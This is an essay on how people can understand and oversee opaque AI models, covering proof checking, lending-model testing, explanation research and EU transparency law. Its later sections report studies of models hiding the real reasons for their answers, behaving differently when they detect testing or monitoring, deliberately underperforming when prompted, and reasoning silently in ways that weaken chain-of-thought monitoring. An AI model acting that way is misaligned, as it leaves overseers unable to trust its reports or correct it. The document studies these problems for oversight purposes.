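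Volunteers tried to shorten it by deleting everything the final theorems didn't use. Jay reports that this would have removed only about 8 per cent, and that the trimmed version never ran. On 25 November, Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic released a version they had rewritten with Claude. It proves the same theorems in about 76,000 lines, which would take 32 weeks to read at the same pace. A day later, Rubinstein (2026) confirmed in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* that it passed all the checks. There is also a version of about 300,000 lines, with notes for human readers.

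So the first proof was about 230 times longer than it needed to be, and nobody could have known this from its length. Deleting unused parts barely helped, because the waste was in how the argument was organised. Something similar may be true of networks. Researchers looking for a circuit usually delete components and keep what remains, which can't reveal a simpler way to organise the same computation. But a rewritten network would have to give the same outputs as the original, including those that follow no neat pattern, while a rewritten proof only has to prove the same theorem.

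### True, but why?

Several days after the checks, Kevin Buzzard, an expert on formal proof at Imperial College London, said, "At the minute, we don't even know why the theorem is true". McBurnett (2026) quotes him in *After the heroes*, along with the mathematician Terence Tao, who wants mathematicians to give less credit for being first to a proof and more for "digesting" it, until a result has "its right proof rather than its first proof".

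Until recently, a proof that showed a theorem was true usually also helped people understand it. The *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics*, which researchers drew up in June 2026, describes proofs as giving the highest degree of certainty and also imparting understanding. In *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, De Toffoli and Duede (2026) think that mathematicians should now insist on proofs that people can understand and share. One of their reasons is that anyone can, in principle, check such a proof without trusting someone else.

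In practice, nobody could do that for the classification of finite simple groups. A readable proof can also be wrong. On the day Alpöge released his code, another mathematician posted Alessandro Masullo's 940-page proof of a more general form of the hypothesis, written without AI. An expert had been reading it for months. About eight hours later, readers using AI models had reported problems in it (Torres, 2026, *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*). "Empty triumph" therefore seems unfair to the Lean proof, which settled whether the hypothesis is true when a far more readable document hadn't. De Toffoli and Duede are more convincing when they say that mathematicians want more from a proof than to know whether a statement is true.

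Beisbart's *Digging deeper with deep learning* draws on several philosophical accounts of understanding to list the conditions for understanding why something is so. A person needs an explanation that is correct, at least in its main points, and contains no irrelevant information. She must accept it and have good reason to. She must also be able to work with it, for example by putting it in her own words or saying what would follow if the facts were a little different.

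In late November, mathematicians had a correct argument and excellent reasons to accept it, but it was full of irrelevant material and nobody could work with it. Both problems can shrink with effort, and they already have. *The architecture of the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (2026) divides the argument into one hard estimate and two well-understood steps. The estimate puts an upper limit on certain sums over prime numbers. If the hypothesis were false in one direction, those sums would exceed the limit, and a symmetry then rules out the other direction. A mathematician who takes the estimate on trust can understand the rest, which Lean has confirmed follows from the estimate.

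Most of the code isn't specific to this problem. Jay reports that the final argument needs only 6.6 per cent of the original proof. The rest builds tools for it, including many established theories that Mathlib had never contained. Experts in those theories already understood much of what they were reading. Plus Maths' *Jack Thorne on the proof of the Riemann hypothesis* reports that by 1 December, Thorne was able to lecture on the proof to hundreds of mathematicians in Cambridge.

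This is the clearest case so far of an AI producing something enormous and unreadable that people then began to understand within days. It doesn't show that the same will happen with networks, because the proof consists of smaller results that are each true by themselves. A reader can learn one, rely on it and use it in another proof. A network's parameters aren't true or false, and most of them mean nothing without the others.

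### Predicting orbits without gravity

Beisbart applies the conditions to a network that forecasts the weather. Its designers used almost no knowledge of the weather to build it, but it forecasts about as well as a leading physical model. A scientist can learn from the network that there will be a thunderstorm without understanding why. The network may contain an explanation, but she typically doesn't know whether it does, so she can't accept the explanation or work with it.

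In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Keyon Vafa and colleagues (2025) tested whether a network that predicts well has also learned the theory behind its data. They used Newton's law of gravity to simulate many solar systems, and trained a transformer to predict where each planet would be next. Its predictions were very accurate, even for solar systems it hadn't seen. Then they trained it further to output the force on a planet, which anyone who knows the law can easily calculate.

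The network did badly. When a program searched for a formula that fitted the network's predicted forces, it found a nonsensical expression with one sine inside another instead of Newton's law, and different samples of solar systems led to different formulas. The network seems to have learned a collection of shortcuts that were good enough to predict orbits.

Astronomers were once in a similar position. Johannes Kepler described the planets' orbits as ellipses almost eighty years before Newton published his law of gravitation, but ellipses don't help with tides or cannonballs, while Newton's law covers all three. In *The Role of Rigor in Artificial Intelligence*, Nguyen (2026) treats this kind of reach as typical of scientific theories and contrasts it with what researchers know about networks. They know, for instance, that more computing power tends to improve performance and that a network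 retrained on new data forgets some of the old, but such regularities usually hold only in closely related settings.

Vafa and colleagues' result doesn't show that networks can't learn theories. In *From Kepler to Newton*, Ziming Liu and colleagues (2026) changed the setup of a similar network, for example by training it on slightly noisy positions, and it learned to fit ellipses. When they limited its input to the most recent positions, it could no longer fit a whole orbit, and its internal activity came to represent Newton's forces instead. Someone who checked only the predictions of the next position might rate the two networks equally good. To find out which one had learned Newton's law, a researcher has to examine their internal activity or test them on a new kind of task.

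A good theory also has known limits. According to general relativity, the error in Newton's law is roughly GM/rc², where M is the mass of the attracting body, r the distance from its centre and c the speed of light. This is about one part in 40 million for Mercury and about a sixth at the surface of a neutron star, so physicists know in advance where they can rely on the simpler law. But Newton's formula doesn't contain this information, and nobody had it for more than two centuries. A new theory can be as risky as a network outside the range where it has been tested. Physicists have had longer to find out where their theories fail, while a bank usually replaces its lending model long before anyone learns where it fails.

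### Learning about the world from an opaque model

A scientist may not care how a network works if she can learn something about the world from it. Sullivan argues in *Understanding from Machine Learning Models* that the main obstacle to this is *link uncertainty*, a lack of evidence connecting the model to the thing it represents, rather than the model's complexity or opacity.

Sullivan's main example is a model so simple that the economist Thomas Schelling ran it with coins on a checkerboard. Two kinds of coin represent two groups of people. If more than 70 per cent of a coin's neighbours are of the other kind, it moves to the nearest empty square. After enough moves the board is segregated, even though a coin stays where it is when just 30 per cent of its neighbours are of its own kind. Anyone can understand this model completely. Yet when Schelling published it, it showed only how segregation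 *could* arise. It began to explain real cities years later, when researchers gathered some limited evidence that people's preferences about their neighbours do affect where they live.

Details of how the model works, on the other hand, can stay hidden without any loss. Nobody needs to know where coin 267 went, or which programming language the simulation used. Sullivan concludes that an opaque model can give understanding too, if the evidence for its link to the world is good enough. One of her cases is a network that uses patients' records to predict illnesses such as schizophrenia and severe diabetes more accurately than competing models.

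The checkerboard example supports only half of this. It shows that a transparent model isn't enough, but it hides only unimportant details, and everyone knows the rule that moves the coins. In the medical network, the rule itself is hidden, so doctors need some idea of what in the records the network is responding to before they can gather evidence that it has found a cause of diabetes. Opacity therefore makes the link harder to establish, even if Sullivan is right that the link is what matters in the end.

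How much of a network researchers must understand depends on the question. The mathematicians who trained a network on knots only needed to find out which three quantities mattered most, and could then do the rest themselves. Beisbart also accepts that networks can supply useful information to a wider investigation even when they don't provide an explanation. This doesn't help an overseer much, though. Someone who has to judge a lending model is trying to understand the model itself, and evidence about borrowers can't replace knowing what the model will do.

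### What grandmasters learned from AlphaZero

AlphaZero, a DeepMind program, learned chess by playing against itself and became much stronger than any human. If people can't understand what such a network has learned, they shouldn't be able to learn from it. Lisa Schut and colleagues (2025) tried to teach grandmasters some of AlphaZero's concepts in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*.

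To find candidate concepts, the researchers compared AlphaZero's internal activity along the line of play it preferred with its activity along worse lines, and looked for patterns that separated the two. They kept only patterns that seemed more typical of AlphaZero's games than of human ones. They also required each concept to be teachable, meaning that a weaker version of AlphaZero could learn it from examples and apply it to new positions.

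Four grandmasters, all current or former world champions, took part. Each first chose moves in positions that illustrated the concepts, then saw AlphaZero's moves in those positions, and finally chose moves in new positions that illustrated the same concepts. All four matched AlphaZero's moves more often at the end than at the start, by 6 to 42 percentage points.

That is encouraging, but the evidence is limited. Each player saw at most a few dozen positions, so the smallest gain could be due to a single move. The study had no comparison group that practised without seeing AlphaZero's choices, and the new positions might have been a little easier. The result also can't show how much of AlphaZero's knowledge people in general could learn, because the researchers selected concepts for being teachable and the pupils were among the best chess players in the world.

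What the players learned is also hard to classify. They saw only examples of the concepts, without names or definitions. They gained the ability to reach the right conclusion in a similar case, which by Beisbart's conditions is one of the abilities that go with understanding. But they may not have been able to say why the move was right, just as most fluent speakers can't state the rules of their grammar.

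### When an AI does the explaining

Language models can put explanations into words and answer questions about them, which AlphaZero couldn't. Rubinstein has already worked with Claude and two other AI systems to write a guide to the proof of the Riemann hypothesis in the style of traditional number theory. The 265-page version of 22 November derives the hypothesis from a main inequality, but it reduces that inequality to thirteen further assumptions, none of which it proves outright. It numbers these assumptions, so a reader can see exactly how much of the explanation is missing.

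Other explanations have gaps that are much harder to see. Torres describes an October 2026 paper by Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen about OpenAI's proof of a result on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluid flow. OpenAI published a written proof and a Lean version, which a computer checked successfully. The three authors show that the two versions don't correspond, so the check of the Lean code is no evidence that the written argument is right. A reader who knew that a computer had approved "the proof" could study the written version carefully and accept an argument that no computer had checked.

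The same thing can happen when a model explains itself. Claude 3.5 Haiku claimed to have carried the one when it had added two numbers in a different way. To measure how common this is, Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint about the answer (*Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, 2025). If a model switched to the hinted answer, the hint was probably the reason, and an honest account of its reasoning should have mentioned it. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in only about 25 per cent of these cases, and DeepSeek R1 in 39 per cent. Both models are now old, and the test covers only one kind of influence. But it shows that we can check an explanation without already knowing how the model works, by changing something and seeing whether the explanation accounts for the result.

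Researchers can also use such experiments to train models to give better explanations. In *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, Belinda Li and colleagues (2025) used existing interpretability methods to find out, for example, which words in a question had affected a model's answer. They then trained models on tens of thousands of these findings, and the models could explain some new cases correctly. A model generally explained its own workings better than a different model did, even a more capable one, which suggests that models have some access to their own workings that an outside observer lacks.

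It isn't clear how far such training can go, because a model that learns from existing methods may also learn their mistakes. The best check on an explanation is still whether it correctly predicts cases that weren't used to produce it. The AI-written descriptions of neurons did well on this test, since text that researchers wrote from them activated the neurons strongly. People can apply the test to an explanation of a lending model without understanding how the AI arrived at it. If the explanation is that missed payments never raise a borrower's limit, the bank can search for a borrower whose limit they do raise. Finding one would refute the explanation, but finding none wouldn't prove it, and there is no tool like Lean for proving most claims about large networks.

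## How much of a model must an overseer understand?

A rejected loan applicant, a bank's risk manager and a government inspector may all want a lending model to be transparent, but they want to know different things about it. Hayes, van de Poel and Steen (2022), in *Moral transparency of and concerning algorithmic tools*, allow for this by defining something as transparent when a particular audience can get and understand enough relevant information about it for a particular purpose. They think complete knowledge of an algorithm's parts isn't always necessary or sufficient. A full list of a lending model's parameters wouldn't show, for example, that the bank's staff approve whatever the model recommends.

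On this definition, a network could be transparent enough for a particular job even if no one could ever fully understand it, and these jobs vary widely. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes three positions an overseer can hold. A clerk *in the loop* approves each decision, a manager *on the loop* watches and steps in when something looks wrong, and a board *over the loop* sets the aims and reviews overall results. *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), divides oversight by timing into auditing a model before release, monitoring it in use and investigating incidents afterwards.

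Such overseers mainly want to correct one decision, predict where the model will fail, rule out some forbidden behaviour, or decide whether to release the model.

### One lending model, four questions

Suppose a bank's lending model is a network with 33 million parameters. It takes 100 yes-or-no facts about an applicant and outputs the largest loan the bank should offer. The bank calls a loan ruinous if the monthly repayments would exceed half the borrower's monthly income.

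| The overseer's question | Explanation of one decision | 3,000 random tests without a failure |
|---|---|---|
| Why did this applicant get no loan? | Answers it | No answer |
| How often does the model make ruinous loans? | No answer | Probably less than 0.1% of the time |
| Could any application lead to a ruinous loan? | No answer | No answer |
| Should the bank use the model? | Little help | Part of the answer |

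When the model offers an applicant nothing, a clerk can investigate without looking inside it, by rerunning her application 100 times and changing one fact each time. Suppose only one of these changes affects the offer. Removing the court judgment for debt from her file raises it to $12,000. She has never been to court, and the judgment turns out to belong to someone with the same name. The bank corrects the file and lends her the money.

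If the judgment really is hers, the same explanation is less useful. *Justified or Just Convincing?* (2026) separates explanations that help people predict what a model will do from explanations that help them judge whether an answer is correct. The clerk knows what the model would have done without the judgment, but not whether refusing her was sensible. That depends on how often people with such judgments fail to repay, which is a fact about borrowers. The clerk also doesn't know how the model treats other applicants. The same judgment might make no difference for an applicant with a guarantor.

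To estimate how often the model makes ruinous loans, the bank can run it on 3,000 past applications picked at random. Suppose none of them leads to a ruinous loan. If the true rate were 0.1 per cent, the chance of this result would be 0.999³⁰⁰⁰, or just under 5 per cent. The bank can therefore say with 95 per cent confidence that the rate is below about 0.1 per cent. As a rule of thumb, if n random tests produce no ruinous loans, the bank can say with the same confidence that the rate is below about 3/n.

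This is a strong result for an evening's work, but a bank with 200,000 applications a year could still make about 200 ruinous loans. The limit is also an average over all applicants. If 1 per cent of them are recently widowed, the tests include about 30 such people, and 30 results without a failure only show that the failure rate for that group is below about 10 per cent.

More tests would lower these limits. Three billion tests would take 50 minutes at a million a second, and if all were clean, the rate would be below one in a billion. But the bank doesn't have three billion real applications, so it would have to invent them, and the limit would then apply only to invented applicants.

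Whether *any* application could lead to a ruinous loan is a different question. One example would show that some application could, but the bank can't run all 2¹⁰⁰ possible applications to show that none could. Current software can sometimes prove this for small networks, but not for the largest.

The bank can get this guarantee much more easily by adding a line of ordinary code outside the network that caps every offer at what half the applicant's income would repay. If the recorded income is right, this rules out ruinous loans on every input, whether the model has 33 parameters or 33 trillion. It works because "ruinous" can be defined briefly using facts the bank already has. Nobody has such a definition of unfair treatment of applicants, or of dangerous advice from a chatbot. To rule those out, an overseer has to know something general about the model.

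Whether to release the model depends on the alternative. If the bank's officers make ruinous loans 0.5 per cent of the time, a model that makes them less than 0.1 per cent of the time looks better, even though nobody can explain it. But the officers' mistakes are probably scattered, while a model may make the same mistake about the same kind of person every time. The bank would want to know who those people are before deciding.

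### Do people catch more mistakes when they can see inside?

In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018) tested whether an overseer who can see how a model works is better at noticing when it goes wrong. In four experiments, 3,800 people estimated the prices of apartments in one New York neighbourhood with a model's help.

Some people got a linear model that used two features, the number of bathrooms and the floor area, and others got a linear model that used eight. Half of each group could see the model's parameters, such as $350,000 per bathroom and $1,000 per square foot, while the other half saw only its predictions. The two models gave the same rounded predictions for almost every apartment, so any difference in people's behaviour came from how the researchers presented the model.

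In the first experiment, 1,250 people practised on ten apartments and then judged twelve more. A fifth of them had no model. For each apartment, those with a model guessed what it would predict, saw its prediction, and then estimated the price themselves. The last two apartments were unusual. One had one bedroom and three bathrooms, and the model priced it far too high because it added $350,000 for every bathroom, regardless of how many people could live there.

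As expected, people who could see the two-feature model's parameters were the best at predicting its output. But on ordinary apartments they followed its advice no more closely than people who saw the eight-feature model as a black box, even though following it would have made their estimates more accurate. On the apartment with three bathrooms, people who could see the parameters did worse than people who couldn't, because they stayed closer to the inflated price. A second experiment, with 750 new people and prices divided by ten, had similar results.

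In the third experiment, however, 1,000 participants estimated every price before they learned that there was a model, and seeing its parameters then made no difference to how well they corrected its mistakes. In the fourth, which had 800 participants, some people got a warning when an apartment had an unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms. Among those who got no warning, people who could see the parameters again corrected the model less, but the warning essentially eliminated this difference. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues think the extra numbers had distracted people from the apartment itself.

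The participants were members of the public who spent a few minutes with a model for a dollar or two, so the results may not apply to a professional inspector. One detail of the study supports transparency. The researchers needed apartments that the model would get badly wrong, and they found them by reading its parameters, which showed that it would overvalue bathrooms. They point out that this would have been harder with a black box. Seeing the parameters therefore helped the researchers predict the model's failures, although it made the participants worse at noticing them.

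*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of mechanistic interpretability, accordingly uses separate measures for these abilities. One is how much an explanation raises a person's chance of correctly predicting the model's output, and the other is how much it raises their chance of fixing an error.

Real explanations are also often partly wrong, and Suzuki and Wang recommend assuming that they will always be incomplete. *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (Baer, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) measured how much error people can tolerate. The researchers showed 200 people jagged curves that an AI had supposedly sorted into two classes. In fact, the researchers had chosen the rule themselves. A curve belonged to one class if it had a peak added at a certain place, and to the other if it had a dip there. The curves were full of other peaks and dips, so people needed the explanation,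 which was a coloured band over the part of the curve that mattered. After 20 practice curves with feedback, they predicted the class of 20 more.

| Share of the band in the right place | Predictions correct |
|---|---|
| 100% | 69% |
| 85% | 63% |
| 70% | 54% |
| 55% | 53% |

An explanation that was 70 per cent correct was almost worthless, since guessing would have been right half the time. The difference in results between explanations that were 85 and 100 per cent correct was too uncertain to interpret. Even with perfect explanations, some people did very well while others hardly beat chance, and only 14 of 51 could say afterwards what the rule was. A few predicted well but described the wrong pattern. People's ratings of the explanations tracked their own success at predicting only when the explanations were fully correct, so an overseer's feeling that she understands a model may be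 least reliable when the explanation is bad.

Baer and colleagues tested only one kind of error, a band that had shifted sideways. An explanation that is wrong about one customer in a thousand would probably do much less harm.

Professionals can also be misled. *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (2026) describes a study of 457 clinicians who diagnosed patients with acute respiratory failure. A biased AI that came with explanations lowered their accuracy by 9.1 percentage points, and the explanations didn't help them recognise the bias. *In Defense of Post Hoc Explanations of Medical AI*, however, argues that even approximate explanations can improve clinicians' working understanding of a system and the combined accuracy of clinician and AI.

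Both can be true, because explanations help with some decisions more than others. *Explanations are a Means to an End* (2025) proposes valuing an explanation by how much it could improve a particular decision over what the person could do unaided. In a task where people judged whether a text was positive or negative, most of the explanations it examined had almost no such value, presumably because people could read the text themselves. The clerk's reruns did have value, because nobody could have learned from the applicant's file alone that the court judgment was what mattered.

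Overseers also need to know what to look for. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), 36 people supervised AI agents, programs that carry out tasks by themselves. The participants ran tests and inspected results, but they didn't run the one check that would have exposed a hidden defect. They were about equally confident on every task, though they caught many more defects on some tasks than on others.

Using an AI as the overseer brings a different problem. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) analysed 4,551 judgments by language models that checked other models' work. An elaborate record of how the work was done made some of the checking models confidently reject correct work, though it didn't make them miss errors.

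### Should machines meet a stricter standard than people?

Before the bank had a model, it had loan officers, and nobody could inspect how they reached their decisions either. Zerilli, Knott and colleagues (2018) argue in *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making* that people overestimate how transparent human decisions are and then hold algorithms to a standard that no human meets. They quote a researcher who says that a well-dressed young applicant has a better chance with a human credit checker than "an unshaven, dishevelled bloke". The checker is unlikely to give appearance as the reason. People often don't know why they decided as they did, and they invent plausible reasons afterwards.

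People usually accept such reasons anyway. A loan officer who refuses an application names the factor that seemed decisive and defends it in a sentence or two, without describing what happened in his brain. Zerilli and colleagues support a right to an explanation of algorithmic decisions, but they want the explanation to take the same form. They use the philosopher Daniel Dennett's idea of the *intentional stance*, in which people explain what something does by treating it as if it had beliefs and aims. They prefer explanations such as "It expected you to have trouble repaying, because you missed two payments" to ones about an algorithm's inner structure.

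Günther and Kasirzadeh (2021), in *Algorithmic and human decision making*, reply with the example of Lion Air Flight 610, which crashed and killed 189 people. The aircraft, a Boeing 737 Max 8, had an automatic system that adjusted its angle in flight. When one faulty sensor sent the wrong angle, the system pushed the nose down. From the intentional stance, the system "believed" that the nose was too high. An investigator needs to know why one faulty sensor was enough to produce that belief, and she has to examine the design to find out.

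They also argue that the intentional stance doesn't work for every model. A network that recognises dogs might rely on a quantity such as the seventh power of one pixel's value, divided by the cube of another's and multiplied by two further terms. No ordinary belief about dogs corresponds to that quantity, so they think people have to explain such a network through its design.

The aircraft example shows that explanations of design matter, but engineers had designed that system and could say how it worked, so the example doesn't show that anyone can get a comparable explanation of a trained network. The second argument has a similar gap. Engineers design a network's layers and its training, but the same design can produce a fair or an unfair lending model, so the design may not explain the network's decisions. There may also be fewer unexplainable networks than Günther and Kasirzadeh supposed,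 since researchers have recently described most of the neurons in some large models.

They are more persuasive when they appeal to what people can do about algorithms. Engineers can inspect and change an algorithm far more easily than a brain, so they bear more responsibility for what it does. Zerilli and colleagues accept that decisions should be as transparent as possible when transparency has few drawbacks, which is often the case for a model. The bank can run one application through the model a hundred times with a single fact changed, but a loan officer can't forget the applicant's unshaven face and decide again.

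The number of applications a model handles is another reason for a stricter standard. A prejudiced officer who handles 1,000 applications a year does limited damage, and a refused applicant may get a different officer next time, whereas a model with the same bias applies it to all 200,000 applications.

The comparison with human opacity also leaves out how much people know about one another without examining their brains. If a loan officer has judged 3,000 applications sensibly, the bank's managers can be confident that he won't offer someone a million dollars because her postcode ends in a seven. They know this from a lifetime among people, not from the 3,000 applications. They have no such background knowledge about neural networks, some of which change their answers when someone alters an image too slightly for a person to see. A record of 3,000 sensible decisions is therefore better evidence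 that an officer will keep deciding sensibly than that a network will.

It seems reasonable to demand more testing of a model than of a person. It is less clear that anyone should demand a full account of the model's inner workings, which may be impossible to obtain. Some laws do, however, give people a right to certain explanations.

### Trusting what works

Doctors prescribed aspirin for pain for most of a century before anyone knew how it worked, and they still don't fully know why lithium steadies mood. They trust these drugs because they have seen the results. Plausible theories have sometimes misled doctors. Surgeons long treated breast cancer by removing as much tissue as possible, on the theory that this would stop it from returning, until trials showed that less drastic operations worked as well.

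Some writers on medical AI conclude that accuracy matters more than explanation. If an opaque model finds 95 of every 100 tumours and a readable one finds 90, a hospital that insists on the readable model misses five more. *The virtues of interpretable Medical AI* responds to the charge that such insistence may be a "lethal prejudice" by arguing that clinicians may prefer interpretable systems to more accurate black boxes, which gives designers a reason to build them. That is a fair point about which systems doctors will use, but their preference could still be unwise.

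Durán and Formanek (2018), in *Grounds for trust*, give the philosophical version of the argument for computer simulations. They accept Humphreys's point that no person can check every step of a large simulation. But they think scientists are still justified in believing its results if the process that produces them is reliable, a view they call *computational reliabilism*. They list four sources of evidence for reliability:

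- *Verification and validation*, or checking that the program does its calculations correctly and that its results match measurements.
- *Robustness analysis*, or checking that the results survive changes in the model's assumptions.
- The record of earlier successes and failures with similar methods.
- The knowledge of the experts who build and use the simulation.

A bank can gather much of this for a lending model. It can compare the model's predictions with what past borrowers did, check that trivial changes to an application don't alter the offer, and look at how earlier models performed. Expert knowledge is harder to apply, because nobody put a theory of borrowing into the model. A climate scientist, by contrast, knows the physics that went into a simulation and can tell when a result is absurd.

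Reliability also always depends on conditions. If the bank tested its model on applications from years when interest rates were low, and rates then triple, the limit of 0.1 per cent no longer applies to new applicants.

Sometimes using the model changes the conditions. Researchers once trained a network to predict which pneumonia patients would die, and it rated patients with asthma as less likely to die than others. This was true in the hospital records because doctors sent asthmatic patients straight to intensive care, where the extra treatment saved many of them. A hospital that used the network to decide who could safely go home would have sent home the people whom intensive care was saving. Further tests on records from the same hospitals would only have confirmed that the network was accurate.

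The researchers chose a less accurate model whose parameters they could read and correct. To see the danger, they only had to learn how the model treated asthma and combine that with something they already knew about hospitals. They didn't need a full explanation of pneumonia or of the network. An overseer looking for failures that testing will miss may often need only this kind of partial understanding, but she has to work out which part of the model to understand.

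Trust in test results can also fail because some AI models, unlike aspirin, can recognise when they are being tested. When researchers suppressed Claude Sonnet 4.5's recognition of tests, it behaved badly in them more often. In January 2026, the law firm CMS's *Are AI models deliberately underperforming to evade control?* (2026) reported that AISI had so far found that models could sometimes deliberately do worse when prompted to, but had found no evidence that they tried to do so unprompted. By December, according to the Chinese news outlet 凤凰网科技's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), AISI reported that models sometimes act differently depending on whether they are monitored.

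The calculation with 3,000 clean tests assumes that the model behaves the same way in tests as in real use. The lending network has no way to tell the two apart. If a model can, clean tests are compatible with almost any failure rate in real use, however many there are. An overseer then needs other evidence, such as the model's internal activity or its behaviour after release.

### Reading a model's reasoning

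Many language models write out their reasoning, called a *chain of thought*, before they answer. Suppose the bank replaces its network with such a model, which writes that an applicant has missed two payments but has had a steady job for nine years, and then offers her $8,000. This written reasoning is much easier to read than 33 million parameters, and it may expose a mistake before the bank sends the offer. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025), whose authors came from several AI companies and research groups, recommended that developers monitor chains of thought, but warned that this monitoring misses some misbehaviour and could easily stop working.

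What the clerk can learn from the text depends on several properties that *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) distinguishes. *Legibility* is whether a person can follow the text. *Coverage* is whether it includes all the reasoning the model needed to reach its answer. *Faithfulness* is whether the reasons it gives are the ones that produced the answer. If the applicant's postcode also affected the offer and the text doesn't mention it, the text is legible but incomplete. If the postcode decided the offer and her job played no part, the text is also unfaithful.

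*Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) sets out five conditions that must all hold before an overseer can rely on a model's chain of thought. Even if each condition held nine times out of ten, independently of the others, all five would hold together only 59 per cent of the time.

Written reasoning should be informative about hard problems, because a model that can't solve a problem without writing down its working must do at least some of the work in the text. This reason weakens as models need to write less. AISI therefore measured how hard a mathematics problem models could solve with no written working. 凤凰网科技 reports that earlier models solved problems that take a strong student about 6 minutes, while OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved ones that take about 40. A decision that takes a loan officer 15 minutes is therefore no longer obviously too hard for a model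 to make without writing anything down, although time spent on competition mathematics doesn't convert directly into time spent on lending decisions.

This result is part of a wider trend. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) reports on AISI's tests of new models and finds that many of the properties that let people oversee these models are weakening, some faster than AISI expected.

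OpenAI came to a similar conclusion a few weeks earlier: it expects written reasoning to become a poorer guide as models become more intelligent. Its paper *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) examined how much models can do without written reasoning and how well they can control what they write. Models that are better at predicting text, the basic skill they learn first, can also do more reasoning silently. Some later stages of training can give them more control over what they write. As recently as March, OpenAI had found that models had little such control, and *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that's good* described this as reassuring.

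These measures are imperfect, as OpenAI acknowledges. They concern what a model can do, and a model that could reason silently may still write its reasoning down. The decline may also be partly reversible. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (Bakker and Anwar, 2026) describes an extra stage of training that rewards a model when its written reasoning is informative about its output. Bakker and Anwar tried this on three models whose reasoning had become less useful to overseers, and the reasoning improved in all three.

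That is promising, but text can predict an answer without giving the real reason for it. "Steady job, so offer $8,000" predicts the offer perfectly even if the applicant's postcode decided it. A clerk who reads that the model took the postcode into account has learned something important, but if postcodes don't appear in the text, the clerk should still change the postcode and run the application again.

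## What do laws require to be explained?

In the European Union and the United States, people who are refused a loan have a legal right to some account of the reasons. EU law also requires developers of certain AI systems to give information to the people who use and oversee them. Lenders and developers whose systems rely on large neural networks can comply only if these laws require less than a full account of how the networks work.

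### A phone contract for ten euros a month

In Austria, a mobile phone company refused a customer, identified in court papers as CK, a €10-a-month contract based on an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet, a firm that rates people's ability to pay. CK invoked the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, which entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" when a fully automated decision significantly affects them. In a 2023 case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the EU's highest court held that a credit score can itself count as such a decision if another company relies heavily on it.

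Dun & Bradstreet gave CK a score and told her that it had weighted certain facts about her equally. It argued that trade secrecy excused it from telling her more. The Court of Justice of the European Union's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025) recounts that the information she received showed she had very good credit, although the actual assessment had found her unable to afford €10 a month.

An expert for a Vienna court thought that the firm should disclose the data it had used about CK, its mathematical formula, the value it gave her on each factor, and the ranges within which different people got the same value. To let her check this, it should also list scores that the same formula had produced in the six months before and after hers. A patient person could use this information to recalculate her own score if the formula were short, but for a network of 33 million parameters, disclosing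 the formula would mean disclosing the whole file of parameters.

The Vienna court asked the Court of Justice what CK was entitled to. In February 2025, the judges answered that she had "a genuine right to an explanation" of the procedure and principles the firm had actually applied to her data. The explanation must also be concise and easy to understand, because people need it to contest the decision, so the judges held that neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step is enough. Erasmus and colleagues count a deduction with 11 million premises as an explanation of a mammogram network. That deduction would fail the court's standard, even though it is completely faithful to the network.

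The court's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (Court of Justice of the European Union, 2025), gives a better idea of what would be enough. The company must enable the person to understand which of her data it used and how. It could be appropriate to tell her how far different data would have changed the result. A clerk can find this out for a model of any size by changing a fact in the application and running it again.

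The explanation must still be true, because it has to describe what the company actually did. The Vienna court worried that the right would be useless if companies could give false information and nobody could check it. The Court of Justice partly addressed this by requiring a company that wants to withhold information as a trade secret to show it to a regulator or court, which then decides how much the person may see. An official could check the company's account directly against a short formula, but would find the file of a large network as opaque as everyone else does, and would learn more from being allowed to run the model.

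### What the AI Act adds

The EU's AI Act has stricter rules for systems it classes as high-risk. An annex lists many of these, including systems that assess people's creditworthiness, but exempts systems used to detect financial fraud. The stricter rules therefore cover a bank's lending model but not a fraud model that blocks withdrawals. The Act distinguishes the *provider*, who develops a system, from the *deployer*, who uses it.

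*Article 13* of the EU AI Act requires high-risk systems to be "sufficiently transparent" for deployers to interpret their output and use it appropriately. Providers must give deployers instructions that state the system's purpose, its tested accuracy, and any known or foreseeable circumstances that could make it less accurate or cause harm. The instructions must also describe features that help explain the system's outputs, but only "where applicable".

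This kind of disclosure is closer to the leaflet in a box of medicine than to an account of how the drug works. Without examining any of the lending model's parameters, the provider could report that the rate of ruinous loans was below 0.1 per cent in tests, that the test applications came from years of low interest rates, and that few were from recently widowed people.

The European Commission's text of *Article 14* requires providers to enable the people who oversee a system to "properly understand the relevant capacities and limitations" of the system, notice when it behaves strangely, interpret its output with the tools available, overrule it and stop it. They must also be able to stay aware of *automation bias*, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's advice. But the article qualifies all of these demands with "as appropriate and proportionate", and it gives inspectors no way to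 tell whether someone understood the limitations properly.

*Automation bias in the AI Act* argues that the law, by concentrating on providers, neglects how design and context cause this bias. The experiments with apartment prices support this criticism, because how the researchers presented the model affected how well people corrected its mistakes.

*Article 86*, also in the European Commission's edition, gives a person the right to ask for "clear and meaningful explanations" when a deployer bases a decision on the output of a listed high-risk system and the decision significantly affects her in a way she considers harmful to her health, safety or fundamental rights. The explanations must cover the part the AI system played and the main elements of the decision.

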